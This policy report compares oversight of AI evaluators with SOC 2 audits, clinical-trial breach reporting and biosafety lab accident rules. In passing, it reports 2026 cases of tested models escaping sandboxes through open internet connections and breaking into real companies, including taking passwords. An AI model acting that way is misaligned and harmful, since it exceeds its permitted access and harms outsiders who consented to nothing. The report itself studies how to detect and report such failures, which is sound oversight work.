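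Technology companies already use an audit that divides the work in a similar way. SOC 2, a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, is for companies that handle other organisations' data or run services for them. The company describes its system and controls and states in writing that they meet a set of criteria. An outside accounting firm then tests that statement and gives an opinion on it. The criteria always cover security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the reliability of its data processing.

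A Type I report covers a single date. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is accurate and whether the controls, as designed, would meet the criteria. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often three to 12 months. It lists the auditor's tests and their results, including any control failures.

Suppose an evaluator has a written rule that staff must close every internet connection before a test. A Type I audit might find the rule well designed even if staff often forgot to follow it. In a Type II audit, the auditor could select tests from the past six months and ask for evidence that staff had closed the connections. Only a Type II audit is likely to reveal a fault like Irregular's admitted failure to configure its isolation controls.

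A SOC 2 audit would reveal a containment failure only if containment was within the audit's scope. SOC 2 mostly concerns keeping intruders out and protecting customers' data, so an evaluator could get a good report without anyone testing whether a model could get out. A SOC 2 certificate, such as METR's, is therefore better evidence that an evaluator protects confidential material than that it contains models well. The evaluator also hires its own auditor and normally shows the full report only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential, so an affected party would be unlikely to see it.

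### What AI evaluators could borrow

The back-check is the most useful of these devices for finding misconfigurations. Harmful runs are rare, so someone who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one of the six harmful ones. The fault that makes such runs possible is much easier to find, because it can last for months and affect many machines.

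Suppose, for illustration, that one test machine in five has a connection it should not have. An outsider who tries to reach the internet from ten randomly chosen machines has about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of finding at least one open connection. The test takes minutes and does not require access to a developer's unreleased model, but like any check on connections, it would catch only misconfigurations.

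Suitable checkers would be harder to find for AI testing than they were in Gujarat. The colleges that did the back-checks there held a different certification and would never have audited the plants in the experiment, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked. In AI testing, many of the people with the right skills work for rival evaluators or for developers. Random assignment would also be harder, because there are few evaluators and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggested that complex audits might need assignments of more than a year.

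Reviews of AI evaluators currently resemble peer review more than inspection. AISI chose METR, which it helps to fund, to review its July failure. This may well be a good choice, since few other organisations could do the work, but METR has the same reason to be lenient that led critics to distrust peer review among accountants. METR also lacks the legal powers of a PCAOB inspector. AISI and METR could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance that METR will publish its conclusions whatever they are.

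QC 1000 would be harder to copy because an audit firm judges itself against detailed professional standards, under a regulator that can fine it or bar it from auditing public companies. Without an equivalent for AI testing, an evaluator could write its own standard, wrongly claim to meet it, and face no penalty. A yearly self-evaluation might still help staff notice weaknesses, but outsiders would have little reason to rely on it.

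Auditing offers the least guidance on how to treat affected parties. The PCAOB does not name the company whose audit went wrong, so that company's shareholders may never find out that their auditor was at fault. Inspectors can require the audit firm to correct its work, but an organisation that a model has broken into has to secure its own systems.

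## How do clinical trials report failures by the people running them?

A mistake in a clinical trial can injure someone the same day, while a bad audit usually costs people money, often years later. Trial rules are therefore more detailed than audit rules about who can recommend stopping a trial and how many days a company has to report its own error.

### Who does what in a trial

The sponsor of a clinical trial starts it and takes responsibility for it. The sponsor is usually the company that owns the drug, and it often pays a contract research organisation (CRO) to run some or all of the trial. In some trials, a data monitoring committee examines the results as they come in. An ethics committee judges whether the risks to participants are acceptable, and a regulator authorises the trial and can inspect it.

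| In a clinical trial | Role | Nearest party in an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Starts the trial and answers for it | The developer, or AISI when it runs its own tests |
| Contract research organisation | Runs the trial for a fee | A commercial evaluator such as Irregular |
| Data monitoring committee | Sees unblinded results and recommends whether to go on | None in the 2026 cases |
| Ethics committee | Weighs the risks to participants | None in the 2026 cases |
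| Regulator | Authorises the trial, receives reports, inspects | None that authorises each test |
| Participants | Agree to take the risk | Affected parties, who agreed to nothing |

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, revised its main rules for running trials in 2025. The revised *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2025), known as E6(R3), lets a sponsor transfer its tasks to a service provider, but the sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility for them. According to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*, the main part of the revision took effect in the EU on July 23, 2025, and an annex on less conventional trial designs will follow on January 15, 2027.

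UK law also makes the contractor responsible for whatever the sponsor delegates to it. If the same rule applied to AI tests, Meta could not have closed its case by attributing the misconfiguration to Irregular, because both companies would have been responsible for it.

Once a trial is running, ethics committees depend on the sponsor or the investigators (the doctors who conduct the trial) to tell them that something has gone wrong. In the United States they generally see only blinded data, which do not show who received the drug. In the UK, according to LexBlog, they have no legal duty to review a trial periodically after approving it, although they do look at the documents after a serious breach.

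### How a data monitoring committee works

In many trials, neither the participants nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who a placebo. This blinding stops people's expectations from influencing the results, but it can also hide harm. Suppose that 12 of 400 elderly participants have heart attacks. That might be normal for their age, and nobody can tell without comparing the two groups. Ten heart attacks among those on the drug and two among those on the placebo, for example, would suggest that the drug is causing harm. A data monitoring committee is often the only oversight group that can make this comparison while the trial is running.

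The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how these committees should work. FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026, and the 2006 version stands until the agency finalises the new one, though neither version is binding.

The sponsor usually appoints the members, most of whom are clinicians and specialists in running trials. They should include a statistician, and FDA suggests considering an ethicist when the risks are unusually high. Apart from their fee, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views about the treatment, which it regards as an intellectual conflict of interest.

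A written charter sets out the committee's purpose, when it meets, who may attend, what data it will see and what it can recommend. All the members should agree to the charter before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the first participant enrols, so that no one can adjust the rules to suit results they have already seen.

Data monitoring committee meetings have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and investigators can discuss matters such as recruitment and missing data. They then leave, and a statistician from outside the committee presents the comparison between the groups in a closed session. The committee keeps separate minutes for each part. Afterwards it tells the sponsor whether to continue, change, suspend or stop the trial, and shares only the data the sponsor needs to decide. Committees usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for success.

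The sponsor decides whether to follow its data monitoring committee's recommendations. FDA asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation, and it can request the committee's minutes after the trial ends, so a sponsor that ignored its committee would leave a record of it. In AI testing, if an evaluator's own staff advised stopping a run, the evaluator could overrule them without any outsider learning of it.

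Most trials are not legally required to have a data monitoring committee. FDA's rules require one only for certain emergency studies that enrol people who cannot give consent, for example because they are unconscious. FDA strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious illness, but doubts that it is practical in a short trial, which may end before the members can meet. For such trials, FDA suggests pausing before each increase in dose or appointing an independent monitor who can act faster. The lack of time for a committee to meet matters for AI tests too, since Irregular typically delivers results within two or three days.

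The FDA also warns that a very strict definition of independence could exclude the people who know most about the subject. The ban on ties to competitors would be particularly hard to apply in AI testing, because Irregular works for several rival developers and METR receives free model access from the companies it studies.

### Seven days to report a serious breach

A data monitoring committee looks mainly for harm from the drug. A separate reporting duty covers mistakes by the people running the trial. In the UK, the sponsor must notify the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in writing within seven days of learning of a "serious breach". This means a breach of the trial protocol or of good clinical practice that is likely to significantly affect the participants' safety or the trial's scientific value.

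The UK amended its trial regulations on April 28, 2026, but left the sponsor's duty to report serious breaches unchanged, according to MHRA's *Notification of Serious Breaches of GCP or the trial protocol* (2026). In the EU, Article 52 of the Clinical Trials Regulation also requires the sponsor to notify the member states concerned through the EU's online portal without undue delay, and no later than seven days after becoming aware of the breach.

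In the UK, the seven-day deadline for reporting a serious breach starts when whoever is responsible for reporting learns of it. Suppose a contractor discovers a breach on June 1 but doesn't tell the sponsor until June 15. The report is due by June 22 if the sponsor has kept responsibility for reporting, but by June 8 if it has delegated that to the contractor. MHRA recommends that sponsors' contracts require contractors to tell them about breaches promptly, because otherwise a slow contractor could delay the report without making the sponsor late. It also tells companies not to delay a report while they argue about who should file it.

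A sponsor with clear evidence of a serious breach should report it before or while investigating it. Follow-up reports must repeat everything in the earlier ones and mark what is new. If the sponsor does not report the breach, the investigator or institution should consider whether to report it to MHRA directly and whether to continue the trial at all.

Companies still have to judge what counts as serious. The MHRA's examples of serious breaches from past notifications include giving a whole group of participants three daily doses of a drug instead of one, and emailing 11 participants in a way that revealed their names and addresses to one another. Giving one participant a drug that had expired two days earlier, with no ill effects, was not a serious breach. The sponsor has to document its assessment, and inspectors may later examine it. Google had no duty to explain its reasoning to an inspector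 when it decided that Gemini's three break-ins did not warrant disclosure.

MHRA also has a rule for the counting problem in Irregular's report. A company can report a breach that affects several trials on one form, but it must make clear which trials were affected and how each was affected. Under this rule, Irregular could reasonably have called its cases a single issue, as long as it listed every developer and what had happened in each case. In its *Notification of Serious Breach Form*, MHRA also asks who committed the breach, when the sponsor identified it and when the sponsor notified other authorities.

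Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI each published an account within about a week of discovering a problem, which is about as quick as these rules require. Google took about seven weeks. But the three quicker organisations told the public, while a trial sponsor has to tell only the authorities within that time. MHRA expects companies to disclose serious breaches in their study reports and publications, which may appear much later.

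### BIA 10-2474: late notification at Rennes

In January 2016, a volunteer died after taking part in the first human trial of BIA 10-2474, a drug that acts on the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. The French contractor Biotrial was running the trial at its site in Rennes for the sponsor, the Portuguese company Bial. D'Autume and Duhamel investigated for France's social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, and reported their findings in *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (2016).

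Earlier groups had taken the drug without serious ill effects. On January 6, six healthy volunteers began taking 50 milligrams a day, the highest repeated dose so far, and two others began taking a placebo. One of the eight fell ill on Sunday, January 10, and went into hospital that evening. Biotrial recognised a possible link to the drug, but the next morning it gave the other seven their sixth dose at the usual time. It did not first ask the hospital about the patient, whose condition had worsened in the early hours.

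Bial and Biotrial suspended the trial that afternoon. They did not inform the French medicines agency until Thursday, January 14. Between Wednesday and Friday, the other five volunteers who had taken the drug also went into hospital, four of them with serious neurological symptoms.

D'Autume and Duhamel found three major failings in how Biotrial handled the first case. It continued dosing without checking on the patient, did not tell the other volunteers what had happened or ask whether they still consented, and informed the authorities late. The inspectors also held Bial responsible for the late notification. (Outsourcing-Pharma's *Biotrial criticised over fatal Phase I study by France's social affairs inspectorate* (2016) wrongly reported the second failing as a failure to confirm consent before the study began.)

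French rules required the sponsor to report new safety information "without delay". The inspectors thought this covered Monday's decision to suspend the trial, but they acknowledged that the rules were vague and that Bial and Biotrial had not clearly settled which of them would report. Anthropic and Irregular were similarly unclear about who was checking the internet connection.

Prompt notification probably would not have spared the volunteers their last dose, which they had taken before the companies suspended the trial. It might have improved the monitoring afterward, since the inspectors found that Biotrial did not arrange to monitor the remaining volunteers more closely, particularly for neurological symptoms. The medicines agency could also have warned anyone running a similar trial.

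Regulators have separate rules for urgent dangers, but those rules do not always require faster reporting. Since April 2026, a UK sponsor that takes urgent safety measures has had seven days to notify the authorities in writing, up from three, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*. A deadline like this would suit a report on how an AI evaluator's network came to be open, but it would be far too slow for warning a company that a model had taken its passwords.

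The more serious gap at Rennes was in the protocol's rules for stopping. The protocol said when to suspend dose increases if side effects kept volunteers from their daily activities, but not if side effects put someone in hospital. It also didn't say when to stop dosing within a group. Staff therefore had to decide without a rule on Monday morning, and they kept to the schedule. Anthropic's models likewise kept running for hours because nobody had arranged to interrupt the runs.

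Biotrial disputed the findings. CenterWatch's *Biotrial contests Marisol Touraine's statement, disagrees with IGAS* reported the company's complaint that it received the final report only as the health minister's press conference was ending, although journalists had already seen it. This was poor treatment of a company facing such a serious accusation, but the inspectors had annexed Biotrial's chronology and its comments on their interim findings to the report, so readers could compare the two accounts. The minister gave Biotrial a month to produce an action plan or lose its authorisation for the site, according to a reply published by the Assemblée nationale.

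### False records at Cetero Research

Cetero Research was an American contractor whose Houston laboratory measured the amount of a drug in participants' blood. Manufacturers used the results to show, for example, that a generic drug acted like the original. In April 2009 an employee, Cashton Briscoe, told the company through a lawyer that many of its chemists were falsifying data, and in June he called the FDA. Within a week of his call, Cetero told the FDA about the allegations and said it had hired an outside auditor, according to *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, a ProPublica investigation in Scientific American.

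Cetero later stressed that it had reported the problem itself. Cetero Research (2011) described the problem as inaccurate dates and times that a small number of chemists had recorded. In CenterWatch's *Cetero says FDA's actions 'difficult to understand'*, its chief executive said the company had sent FDA updates about every six weeks for 18 months, and that FDA had refused or ignored its requests to talk. Cetero appeared to have responded as a company should, with an internal investigation, an independent consultant and regular reports to the regulator.

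FDA inspectors visited the laboratory in May 2010 and compared its records with the building's electronic door log. They found at least 1,900 cases in which a technician arrived after the recorded start of the work (FDA, 2010). The door log was valuable because it did not depend on what the chemists had written. An AI evaluator's closest equivalent would be a record of internet traffic kept by someone outside the team that runs the tests.

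The inspectors also found problems with Cetero's investigation. Briscoe had alleged that runs were "fixed", meaning manipulated until they passed. Cetero planned to check this by examining its preparatory runs, but the laboratory had no written procedure for them and no documents confirming which samples it had used. FDA concluded in its July 2011 letter, quoted in Fierce Biotech's *FDA Notifies Pharmaceutical Companies*, that Cetero could not investigate adequately without this documentation. Cetero had also attributed the false times to an attempt to claim overtime, but that did not explain the false records on weekdays, according to MedCity News.

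An evaluator could have the same problem even if everyone involved were honest. Without complete logs, it cannot establish how often its models left the test environment, and a report that it found no further cases is very weak evidence that there were none. Hiring an outsider does not recreate the missing evidence, although the auditor Cetero hired did frankly conclude that the misconduct cast doubt on the data, and FDA agreed.

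FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* eventually divided the affected studies by date. Drug companies had to repeat or reanalyse studies from April 2005 to February 2008. Studies from the following 18 months needed an independent audit of all Cetero's work on them. The audit had to follow a plan supplied by FDA and be sent to the agency whatever the result. FDA accepted studies from September 2009 onwards without further checks, explaining that Cetero had by then ordered staff to stop one of the practices. However, FDA's own inspectors had found deficiencies continuing into December 2010.

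Tracing every result that a fault might have affected is worth copying. Irregular's customers have not published anything comparable for tests run while its machines were online.

The FDA was much less open with the public. It had approved about 100 drugs based at least partly on Cetero's tests, but refused to name the ones it was reassessing because this would reveal confidential commercial information. Its European counterpart published its reasoning and took seven Cetero-tested medicines off the market. The FDA argued that the risk was low and that naming the drugs would cause needless alarm, and it found no evidence that patients had been harmed. It may have been right about the risk, but it did not release its risk assessment, so nobody outside the agency could check. Having a regulator investigate instead of a company does not guarantee the public a fuller account.

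Cetero's fate could also discourage other companies from reporting themselves. It went bankrupt in 2012, and its former lawyer blamed FDA's "overkill". But Briscoe had already called FDA by the time Cetero approached the agency, so the company had little choice.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Trial participants know they are in a trial and have agreed to some risk. They know whom to contact if they feel ill, and the people running the trial must tell them about new dangers. Models from Irregular's customers broke into companies that had agreed to nothing, and most of those companies did not know a test was taking place. The FDA's one legal requirement for a data monitoring committee applies to studies of people who cannot consent. By the same logic, tests that could harm outsiders call for more independent oversight than tests that could harm only volunteers.

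The rules on serious breaches would also need rewriting for AI tests. The UK's legal definition mentions participants and scientific value but not bystanders. The closest equivalent is in the MHRA's guidance, which treats losing control of a trial drug as a serious breach if it puts the public at significant risk. Even then, the company's duty is to tell the regulator. For AI tests, the rules would have to require a direct warning to the affected party.

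A data monitoring committee would probably not have noticed the fault at Irregular. Such a committee reviews results at intervals, and the harmful runs were so rare that it could easily have missed them. Checking whether a network is sealed is a job for a facility inspector.

Inspections can miss failures. The French medicines agency had inspected Biotrial twice in 2014 with favourable results, and the FDA agent who led the Cetero inquiry had visited the Houston laboratory many times over the previous decade. The worst decision at Rennes was made on a single morning, so no earlier inspection could have caught it. Inspectors at Cetero needed an insider to tell them what to look for. An AI evaluator's staff may be equally important in exposing faults, particularly if they can report them to someone other than their employer or its customers.

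AI evaluators also have less reason to hold closed sessions. Trial committees meet in private because early results could influence doctors and participants and so spoil the trial. Disclosing that a model has broken into a real company carries no such risk, and an evaluator that kept it secret would mostly be protecting itself and its customers.

The committee's power to recommend is probably also too weak for AI tests. A trial sponsor usually has time to consider the advice, but a model can move from one company's systems to another's within a single run. Anyone with standing authority to stop an AI test would need to be able to do so without first asking the developer or the evaluator.

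## How do high-containment laboratories report their own accidents?

A pathogen that escapes a laboratory can infect people who, unlike clinical trial participants, never agreed to any risk. In that respect, laboratories resemble AI tests more closely than clinical trials do. High-containment laboratories operate at biosafety levels 3 and 4, the top two of four, and handle microbes such as anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. Those in the United States have had to report accidents to a regulator for more than 20 years, but some belong to the agencies that run the regulator.

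### Whom a laboratory has to tell

Institutions that receive money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research with genetically modified material must have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews experiments and the containment they need. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two who represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. The institution has 30 days to tell NIH about significant accidents, illnesses and violations of NIH's rules, but it must report a possible exposure in a high-containment laboratory immediately.

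The outside members are usually a minority, and they depend on the staff to tell them what went wrong. But if an AI evaluator had to report containment failures to a committee like this, at least two outsiders would know about a failure before the evaluator decided what to publish.

NIH's rules apply as a condition of its funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, and that the only federal biosafety oversight backed by legal penalties is the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a list of especially dangerous microbes and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, runs the program jointly with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture (USDA).

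A laboratory must register with the program before it can work with a listed agent, and must name a "responsible official" who answers for its compliance. It must report any theft, loss or release. As CDC described the rule in 2014, the laboratory must notify the program immediately after discovering the incident and send a written report within seven calendar days. Reporting in two steps would suit AI evaluators well, because an initial private notice would reduce the haste that Anthropic blamed for some of the errors in its July account.

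The law also requires the two departments to tell Congress each year how many reports they received and of what kind, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021). A separate annual report for the public has existed only since 2016.

### What a count of releases can show

The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases in 2024, nine of losses and none of thefts, according to its tenth annual report, the newest in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. Registered laboratories made 83 of the release reports. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as diagnostic labs that handled a sample without full protection and later learned what was in it.

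| Releases reported in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Little or no risk of exposing a worker | 42 |
| Exposure, but no health services needed | 7 |
| Exposure, with health services provided | 224 |
| Total | 273 |

Laboratories gave 945 people medical checks, monitoring or treatment. Nobody fell ill, and no infection spread to the surrounding community.

In these figures, a "release" can be a bite from an infected animal or a failure of protective equipment, and it rarely means that a microbe reached the outside world. Under an equally broad definition, an AI evaluator would have to report an open internet connection even if no model had used it. The total would look alarming, but it would help a regulator see which barriers were failing before a model reached anyone. The program breaks down its total by consequence, which keeps it from misleading readers, and an AI regulator would need a similar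 breakdown.

The count is a poor guide to whether laboratories are becoming safer. There were 193 release reports in 2018, according to official correspondence obtained by the advocacy group Judicial Watch, so the total rose by about 41 per cent in six years. That could reflect more accidents, better reporting or more patients with unusual infections. Nobody publishes the number of procedures laboratories carry out, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. Irregular, by contrast, gave a rate but no total.

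A count also includes only the failures that somebody noticed and recognised as reportable. Laboratories often kill a microbe so that colleagues can study it safely, but sometimes the process fails without anyone realising. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) that the number of such failures between 2003 and 2015 was unknown.

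In its annual report, the program cites the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most registered laboratories follow the rules. That is reasonable only if its inspections would have found most problems.

### The 2014 accidents at CDC

The CDC had two serious accidents in its laboratories in 2014. In the first, scientists testing a faster way to identify bacteria treated anthrax samples with chemicals they expected to kill the anthrax. They put a little of the treated material on plates to see whether anything would grow. After 24 hours nothing had, so one of them began moving the samples to laboratories with less protection.

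The scientist then meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the steriliser door and put them back in the incubator. A week later, on June 13, a colleague found anthrax growing on one. CDC (2014) admitted that if the staff had destroyed the plates as planned, nobody would have discovered the problem. It also disclosed four similar incidents at CDC in the previous decade, one of them in the same laboratory.

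The staff reported the growth immediately, and CDC later judged it extremely unlikely that anyone had been exposed to live anthrax. But scientists working nearby first learned of the danger when they saw colleagues closing or decontaminating laboratories. People who may have inhaled anthrax need to know before investigators are sure, yet some staff had wanted to verify more of the facts before telling them, which CDC conceded was a mistake.

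News of the second accident took much longer to reach CDC's leaders. On January 17, a CDC scientist apparently contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1, which can kill people. CDC sent some of the mixture to a USDA poultry laboratory as the mild strain, and chickens given it died. The USDA laboratory tested the sample, found H5N1 and told CDC.

| Date in 2014 | Who learned of the contamination |
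|---|---|
| May 23 | The leader of the CDC team that had sent the sample |
| June 23 | The branch chief and a second CDC team that had been using the virus |
| July 2 | The director of the influenza division |
| July 9 | The Federal Select Agent Program and CDC's senior leadership |

The leadership therefore learned of the contamination 47 days after the team leader did. For the first month, the second CDC team kept using the contaminated virus without knowing what was in it. It found out only after odd test results led it to ask for a check. All the work took place under conditions suitable for H5N1, and no one is known to have been exposed.

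CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) concluded that the delay in reporting the accident did not appear to be deliberate. The team leader first thought that the error had wasted a colleague's resources, and later decided that no report was necessary because the virus had stayed inside high-containment laboratories and so had not been "released". The division director then waited six days for a meeting that everyone concerned could attend. The USDA laboratory that found the contamination gave no sign of planning to tell the regulator either. It told only the laboratory that had supplied the specimen, and no one else heard until that laboratory's staff passed the news on.

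In its report, CDC blamed poor professional judgement and ambiguous rules. The official guidance, issued by the Federal Select Agent Program, did not say that an unauthorised transfer counted as a release. CDC helped to run that program, so it was the operator that had misunderstood the rule, the investigator that found the rule unclear, and one of the two regulators responsible for explaining it. It deserves some credit for criticising the program's guidance, although the criticism also made its own staff look less negligent.

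The investigation of the contamination itself was thorough. The scientist described a careful procedure that would have taken at least 90 minutes, but electronic door and freezer records and a handwritten sign-out showed that the scientist had only 51 minutes, including the time to shower and change. The scientist had kept no notes of the work and admitted hurrying to get to a meeting. As with the door log at Cetero, the decisive evidence came from records rather than from the memory of the person under investigation.

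APHIS investigated both accidents separately, and in the anthrax case it found more than CDC had reported. Stobbe (2014), in *Second probe details more CDC anthrax lab problems*, described expired disinfectants, dangerous germs carried in Ziploc bags and potentially exposed workers who waited five days to be examined. CDC mentioned none of these in its account, although it did admit to inconsistent decontamination and an overwhelmed clinic. The public learned of the APHIS findings because a congressional committee released a summary, three days after CDC published its report.

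In the flu case, CDC said that its investigation and the one by APHIS shared many findings. CDC received the APHIS report on July 29 and published its own on August 15, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds. Two investigators can check each other properly only if each records its conclusions before seeing the other's.

### Why the regulator was not fully independent

Three years later, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) judged that a regulator should be structurally separate from the organisations it oversees, and found that the program was not, because CDC and APHIS both owned laboratories registered with it.

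CDC and APHIS had tried to reduce their conflict of interest. Each placed its inspectors and almost all of its laboratories in different parts of the organisation. In 2012 they agreed that APHIS would lead every inspection of a CDC laboratory, and in 2015 that CDC would lead every inspection of a USDA laboratory. But APHIS still led at least three of the USDA inspections after that, and its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change. CDC inspectors also continued to take part in inspections of CDC laboratories because APHIS lacked some of the expertise.

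Keeping the regulator within CDC and APHIS let inspectors consult the agencies' scientists about unfamiliar techniques and let the program respond quickly to emergencies. These advantages matter in a field with few experts, and AI testing has the same shortage. But the more inspectors rely on an agency's scientists, the harder it is for them to criticise those scientists' laboratories.

The program's record on penalties also raised doubts. It had referred various laboratories to the health department's inspector general when microbes survived a process meant to kill them, but it did not refer the department's own laboratories, which include CDC's, after two incidents in 2014. Between 2003 and 2016, the program suspended or revoked the registrations of ten laboratories, only one of them federal. No federal laboratory had ever paid a civil fine. The inspector general's office said that such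 a fine would only move money within the government and that other measures worked better. The first point is sound, but it means government laboratories need to face some other consequence.

GAO also found that inspectors spent much of their time counting vials and checking records, even whether "Rob" on one list was "Robert" on another. These checks were meant to prevent theft, but no laboratory had reported a theft since reporting began in 2003, and the recent accidents had concerned safety. Officials acknowledged that it is easier to check whether a door has a lock than whether people work safely behind it. An inspector of AI evaluators could likewise check that a containment policy exists without trying to reach the internet from a test machine.

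GAO also looked at how other regulators handled independence and openness:

| Regulator | Separation from the sites it inspects | What it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Select Agent Program | Shares its parent agencies with some laboratories; the two agencies are supposed to inspect each other's | Annual totals, but not laboratories' locations or details of violations |
| Great Britain's Health and Safety Executive | Oversees no laboratories belonging to its own agency | Licences, enforcement actions and prosecutions |
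| Switzerland's regulator | Shared a hierarchy with one laboratory, so another jurisdiction took over that inspection permanently | Some licence information on request, but not workers' exposures |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Congress split it from the body that promoted nuclear power in 1974 | Locations of plants and inspection reports |

The Swiss arrangement is useful for a small field because it moves only the inspections that create a conflict of interest. The American arrangement had a similar aim, but it depended on officials remembering to follow it.

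The program has since changed its procedures but not its basic structure. GAO now lists all 11 of its recommendations as implemented. CDC and APHIS adopted a joint inspection procedure in December 2017 and check before and after each inspection that the right agency is leading it. They commissioned an outside review, completed in March 2019, which made eight recommendations on independence. A senior official said that an independent board would regularly assess the risks from then on. Much of GAO's evidence for these improvements came from the program itself.

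The new procedure also appears narrower than the agreement that APHIS broke. It requires CDC to lead inspections of laboratories owned by APHIS, whereas the 2015 agreement covered every laboratory owned by USDA. In November 2015, APHIS broke the agreement by leading an inspection of another USDA agency's laboratory. The new procedure would apparently allow that inspection. CDC and APHIS still run the program together. AISI would be in a similar position if the UK made it the regulator of AI tests while it continued to run its own.

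### Pirbright: when the regulator is also a customer

The British regulator is independent partly because of an accident. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright in Surrey. The virus, which infects cattle, sheep and pigs, had come from a site shared by the government-funded Institute for Animal Health and Merial, a commercial vaccine maker. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from old drains into the soil, and that vehicles had then carried contaminated mud off the site. The institute owned the drains, but there had been disagreement about who should maintain them.

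The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) licensed and inspected work with animal viruses at Pirbright, and was also a major customer of the institute. Such a regulator may pay part of the cost of any repair it orders, through higher prices or a larger grant. This conflict of interest differs from CDC's because Defra did not run the laboratory it inspected. The same conflict could arise in AI testing if a government department bought evaluations from a company whose test environment it also regulated.

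Bill Callaghan, a former chair of Britain's Health and Safety Commission, reviewed the regulations after the outbreak and recommended moving regulation away from Defra. The government gave oversight of animal pathogens to the Health and Safety Executive in 2008. Defra kept the power to issue licences until 2015, according to GAO, and still makes policy. Officials and laboratory staff told GAO that the change had strengthened oversight and given laboratories a single point of contact. They gave no figures on whether it had reduced accidents, which would be hard to show because serious releases are so rare.

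The new regulator cannot fine or prosecute Crown bodies, which are parts of the government, though it can impose other sanctions on them. Moving regulation to a separate agency removed the conflict of interest but did not give that agency full power over government laboratories.

### Dugway: one supplier and nearly 200 recipients

Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, supplied anthrax spores to other laboratories for purposes such as developing detection equipment. Dugway believed it had killed the spores with radiation, but in May 2015 it emerged that some were alive. Over 12 years, Dugway had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories around the world. According to the agencies' documents, nobody became infected.

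A private company in Maryland grew live bacteria from its sample and alerted CDC, though GAO credits the Department of Defense with the discovery. A customer likewise discovered Irregular's open connection. Recipients had also found the contaminated flu virus and the live anthrax that CDC sent to another laboratory in 2006. In 2016, the Department of Homeland Security discovered that a private laboratory had been sending one of the department's training centres a toxic form of the poison ricin since 2011.

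These cases suggest that a supplier's customers are an important safeguard but can take years to notice a fault. If each of 200 recipients independently had a 1 per cent chance of detecting live spores, the probability that at least one would detect them would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. In practice, the recipients' chances were not independent, like those of Irregular's customers, because the recipients had all received the same assurance that the spores were dead.

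Dugway's own checks could easily have missed the surviving spores. After CDC's 2014 accident, the agency treated 50,000 anthrax spores with the chemicals its scientists had used, and only four grew. A laboratory that tested a random tenth of that batch would have had about a 66 per cent chance (0.9^4) of missing all four.

Inspectors had not been looking for this fault. Some experts GAO consulted thought that the program had paid too little attention to whether laboratories' procedures worked, and that this might have contributed to the accidents of 2014 and 2015. The program replied that validating procedures was the laboratories' responsibility. In January 2017, it introduced requirements for laboratories to validate the processes they use to kill microbes.

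The Maryland company reported the fault it found to a regulator, and the authorities could then trace the other recipients. In the flu case, the recipient told only CDC's own team, and the regulator heard nothing for almost seven weeks. A customer that discovers a fault in an AI evaluator's environment should therefore tell someone besides the evaluator, particularly if other developers use the same machines.

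The specialist laboratories that received Dugway's shipments could test them, an advantage the organisations reached by Irregular's tests lacked. The authorities also established how many laboratories had received live anthrax and over what period, whereas Irregular has not published how many organisations its tests reached.

### Do penalties discourage people from reporting?

Someone who reports an accident may be giving evidence to the people who can punish them. Fines under the Federal Select Agent Program can reach $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for a laboratory for each violation. But laboratories that report a release seldom face the program's strongest sanctions. In 2024, the program did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and it referred one laboratory for possible fines, over its inventory and other records. The 273 release reports show that the threat of penalties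 does not stop all reporting, although nobody knows how many incidents laboratories did not report.

Confidential hotlines have not filled that gap. The inspectors general of the two departments take safety and security reports from the public, but have received no more than five a year since 2015. There may be little to report, few people may know about the hotlines, or insiders may not trust them.

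CDC's two accidents offer some evidence about what delays a report. The anthrax scientists reported theirs at once, but the flu team leader did not, which CDC's investigators attributed to misunderstanding and poor judgement. The investigators may have been right, but they were interviewing employees of their own agency who could face disciplinary action and so had good reason not to admit that they were afraid.

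CDC's director, Tom Frieden, called for appropriate discipline for staff who knowingly broke protocol or failed to report an incident, according to Medical Xpress (2014). Disciplining staff for not reporting gives them a reason to report. But CDC had also promised "appropriate personnel action" against those who contributed to the anthrax accident, which might make scientists hesitate to report honest mistakes. A deadline could do more to prevent delays like the flu team's. USDA later began requiring its laboratories to report all incidents to senior department officials within two business days, according to GAO.

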